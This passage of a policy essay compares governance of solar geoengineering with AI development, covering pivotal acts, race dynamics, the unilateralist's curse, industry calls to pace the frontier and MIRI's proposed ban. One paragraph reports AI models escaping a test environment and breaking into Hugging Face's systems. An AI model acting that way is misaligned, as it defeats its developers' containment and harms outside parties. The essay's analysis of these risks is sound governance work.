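Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. If neither planned to shut the other down, winning would be worth 0.4 and losing 0.3. Racing alone would then be worth −0.02, so neither would want to start. Each might still race out of fear that the other would, but a credible promise not to race could prevent that. In this example, the expectation of a pivotal act turns a problem that reassurance could solve into a much harder conflict. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" in a fuller model, where developers deploy early even though they expect to lose by it, because the winner takes most of the prize while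 everyone shares the risk.

As an alternative, Critch proposes a "pivotal process" in which many institutions each do part of the work. For example, states and companies might separately make the internet more secure and install devices that could disable hardware that appeared to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague, and that somebody would still have to monitor computers everywhere and deal with countries that refused. A commenter on Critch's earlier post thought the real disagreement was over whether anyone could persuade global institutions to act. In the commenter's view, supporters of pivotal acts had considered outside help but doubted it would come.

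Events in 2026 partly support Critch, because outsiders did respond to evidence. In April, the AI company Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. The administration later had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and made its competitor OpenAI delay the full release of another (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). But the response came from one government, which was controlling companies on its own territory with few published rules and had no such power over developers in China.

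### The resemblance to emergency SAI

The argument Critch criticises in his two posts has the same structure as the case for using SAI in an emergency, though the posts do not discuss SAI. In both, the premises are that disaster is close, that other actors will not prevent it in time, and that one actor can. The conclusion is that this actor should go ahead without waiting for consent.

The last step needs more support than it usually gets. Emergency SAI might come too late to restore an ocean current that had already collapsed. A pivotal act might fail because the AI performing it did not share its makers' goals, and its makers would be the ones judging that risk. If several developers could act, the one most confident in its own system would probably go first, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that this developer would be overconfident.

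A government could also prepare for SAI more openly than a company could prepare to destroy its competitors' chips. The government could show other countries a fleet built for emergencies, agree with them on conditions for using it and even share control. The company would have good reason to hide its plan, and could hardly ask its competitors to help supervise it.

In one respect, burning GPUs is more like bombing another state's SAI airbases than like deploying SAI. Both attacks would stop someone else's programme, and both would be easiest to justify before the programme had done any harm. Critch accepts that humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers holding that power. Similarly, one might accept that states need some means of stopping a reckless SAI programme without wanting a rival operator to have it.

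*Pivotal acts means something specific*, a LessWrong post, criticises the term "pivotal act" for nudging people towards heroic actions, which are mostly not how complex systems become safer. That criticism applies well to SAI, where even a dramatic launch would have to be followed by decades of routine flights, measurement and negotiation.

### How far the technologies are alike

A few writers have compared solar geoengineering and AI directly. In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) draw lessons for solar geoengineering from AI, gene editing and carbon dioxide removal. They look to AI for lessons about security and restraint, and warn that the comparison is meant to orient rather than predict. Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, draws lessons in the other direction in *Governing the unprecedented: climate lessons to AI safety*. Schwab argues that in both fields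 a few actors could force a change on the whole planet, and that the time for setting rules shrinks once investors arrive. LessWrong's automated screening rejected Schwab's essay under its rule against reliance on AI writing, so the essay carries little authority, but Stardust's fundraising fits the point about investors.

Neither piece mentions pivotal acts or compares the two technologies feature by feature. The table does so using the evidence on each.

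| Feature | SAI | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | About ten states, of which two could resist strong opposition | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, and their governments |
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Far higher, for chips, data centres and power |
| Private profit | Little, except for suppliers | Very large |
| Visibility | Aircraft, bases and plumes are hard to hide | Data centres are hard to hide, but a model's abilities are not |
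| Reversibility | Easy at first, dangerous once a programme is large | A company can withdraw its own service but not a model others have downloaded |
| Whether others can cancel it | No working method yet | Defensive AI might stop some attacks but perhaps not a loss of control |
| Who bears the harm | Everyone, but some regions more than others | Possibly everyone, including the developer |

The largest difference between deploying solar geoengineering and deploying AI is profit. A state that cooled the planet could not charge other countries for the cooling, whereas AI companies already sell their product. Anthropic has told investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). That is about 300 times the yearly cost that Stardust's staff and adviser estimate for a full SAI programme. Solar geoengineering also attracts people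 seeking profit, as *Profit-seeking solar geoengineering exemplifies broader risks of market-based climate governance* (Surprise, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) discusses. But unlike an AI company, a firm like Stardust can earn serious money only if a government decides to deploy.

AI is also already in use, whereas a government could still keep SAI from starting. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, which makes even a temporary halt expensive. This dependence somewhat resembles termination shock, since stopping does more harm as the programme grows. The resemblance is limited, because a fall in share prices would not reverse when development resumed, but it also would not warm every country.

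AI development is easier to hide than preparations for SAI. Other states could watch a government build an SAI fleet, but an AI developer can train a new model in a data centre it already owns. Outsiders may learn what the model can do only when the company tells them or something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the escaped models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

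### Whether the least cautious developer sets the risk

In Weitzman's free-driver model, the country that wants the most SAI sets the level for everyone, and countries that want less add none. The least cautious AI developer might similarly set the level of danger, but the risks from different developers add up.

If five developers each have an independent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risks combine in the same way as the chances of a mistaken SAI deployment.

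| Situation | Four cautious developers | Fifth developer | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% each | 10% | 13.5% |
| The four halve their risk | 0.5% each | 10% | 11.8% |
| The four close down | None | 10% | 10% |
| The fifth becomes as careful as the rest | 1% each | 1% | 4.9% |

The least cautious developer accounts for most of the danger, and the others cannot bring the total below 10% by changing their own systems. The free-driver model fits so far. It also shows why rules that bind only careful companies achieve little, which critics also say about the non-use agreement.

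The analogy is weaker for motives. A free driver would stop cooling the planet at the level it prefers, and a second country that wanted no more cooling than that would have no reason to start its own programme. An AI company gains little from a rival's success and has more reason to speed up when the rival pulls ahead, so a race between companies has no comparable stopping point.

Cautious developers may also change what the careless one does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a careful company can start a "race to the top", because competitors copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. In the example, if the four cautious developers influenced the fifth to cut its risk from 10% to 6%, the total would be 9.7%, slightly below the 10% risk if the four had never existed. If competition with them instead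 made the fifth hurry and raised its risk to 14%, the total would be 17.4%. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody can observe how the other companies would have behaved without it.

One careful actor could also help by sharing what it learns. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a "flipside" to the unilateralist's curse: if a single state learned how to make AI reliably follow human intentions and shared the method, other states would probably adopt it. SAI offers a weaker version of this benefit, because a state could share a better way to monitor the stratosphere but could not by itself produce a temperature that everyone liked.

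### Restraint among AI companies

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories were especially worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

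The statement did not call for any company to slow down immediately. Nolan explains that a company slowing alone would risk falling behind less careful rivals, so the companies wanted a neutral party to verify that everyone was slowing down. A state, by contrast, can refrain from SAI for as long as it likes without losing a market, though it might feel the same pressure if it came to see SAI as a contest for status or security.

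AI companies can sometimes hold back without waiting for competitors, though withholding one flawed model is easier than stopping work on the next. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its own training and cut off its researchers' access to the prototype. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because the model fell short in safety tests, Reuters reported. But OpenAI released a successor in November, so the decision delayed it by weeks and did not make it fall behind its competitors.

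Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. In November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. It would also limit how fast AI could help build its successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could be used to develop the next one. He rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Banks makes much the same argument for American leadership in SAI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

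David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself, Axios reported in December. He had already told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks prefers product liability to official approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says fears about AI are "becoming a panic".

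The charge of capture deserves to be taken seriously. Karpf, who is no ally of the industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial races are dangerous but objects to letting the leading company decide the pace. Stardust is in a similar position because it wrote the first rules for a product it hopes to sell. A rule can be good even if the company that wrote it benefits, but the company's interest is a reason to ask whether the rule would disadvantage it in any way, and to let somebody else make the decision.

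Sacks's alternative also has a gap. Liability would make developers more careful about harms they could afford to pay for, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that it can reduce the incentive to deploy too early. But it would deter much less if the possible damage exceeded the company's assets, which is also the problem with insuring against termination shock. And if companies race because each fears the others, telling them individually to stop does not remove that fear.

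### The dispute over cryptographic findings

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They said they would not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power, according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026).

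Accounts of what the NSA did next conflict. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". According to other reports, the companies had paused their research under pressure from the agency, but they announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

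This is close to a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse. Any developer that finds such a weakness can publish it, and publication can't be undone. If several developers each judged whether publication would help defenders more than attackers, the most optimistic one would decide for all of them. By holding back together, OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the two companies also coordinated with the government.

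Two companies in one country can do this fairly easily. It will be harder if more developers can make the same discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned that month against assuming that such findings would stay inside one country or a few companies. Silence can also do harm, because people cannot replace a weak code if they do not know it is weak. If an agency can block disclosure, one overcautious judgement could keep useful information from everyone.

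The curse may not explain the whole dispute, since it applies to actors who share a goal. The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so it might want to keep a weakness secret even when the public would be safer knowing about it. Outsiders cannot tell which aim is behind a request for secrecy. They would have the same trouble if a government cited safety as its reason for keeping SAI research secret.

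### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's safe AI. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. The agreement is closer to Critch's process of many actors than to one laboratory burning everyone's GPUs. It also meets Yudkowsky's demand for frankness, since it specifies what governments would monitor and forbid.

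Like the non-use agreement for solar geoengineering, the proposal would restrict research as well as use, because supporters of both doubt that anyone could stop safely after developing the technology. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), observes that those best able to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. Both proposals face this problem. African governments can refuse SAI on behalf of their people, but they cannot stop American or Chinese aircraft from deploying it.

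The non-use campaign and MIRI differ over whom to recruit first. The campaign would begin with willing governments and hope that a growing norm would restrain the rest. That could work while no large state is committed to deployment. MIRI starts with the two strongest AI powers because an agreement without either would leave much of the danger in place. Horton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about large SAI programmes, and recommend talks between the United States and China that also give weight to the interests of poorer countries.

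They also differ over enforcement. The non-use campaign's five commitments include no inspections, but that omission matters less for a technology that needs a visible fleet. MIRI's proposed agreement relies on inspection because its members would not trust one another. Chips, like the specialised aircraft used in SAI, are scarce equipment that a few manufacturers make and others could count. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher cites nuclear arms control and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. That treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons help with nuclear power in return for not acquiring them. Access to safe AI could serve as a similar reward, but the non-use campaign has no obvious equivalent to offer a country suffering from extreme heat.

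MIRI's proposed halt would last until AI development could proceed without the risks the halt is meant to prevent. In solar geoengineering terms, this is a moratorium, whereas the campaign against using solar geoengineering now seeks a permanent ban. A moratorium gives governments a reason to keep studying safety, but they would need to agree on what evidence would end it. The companies that would gain most from ending it would also hold much of that evidence.
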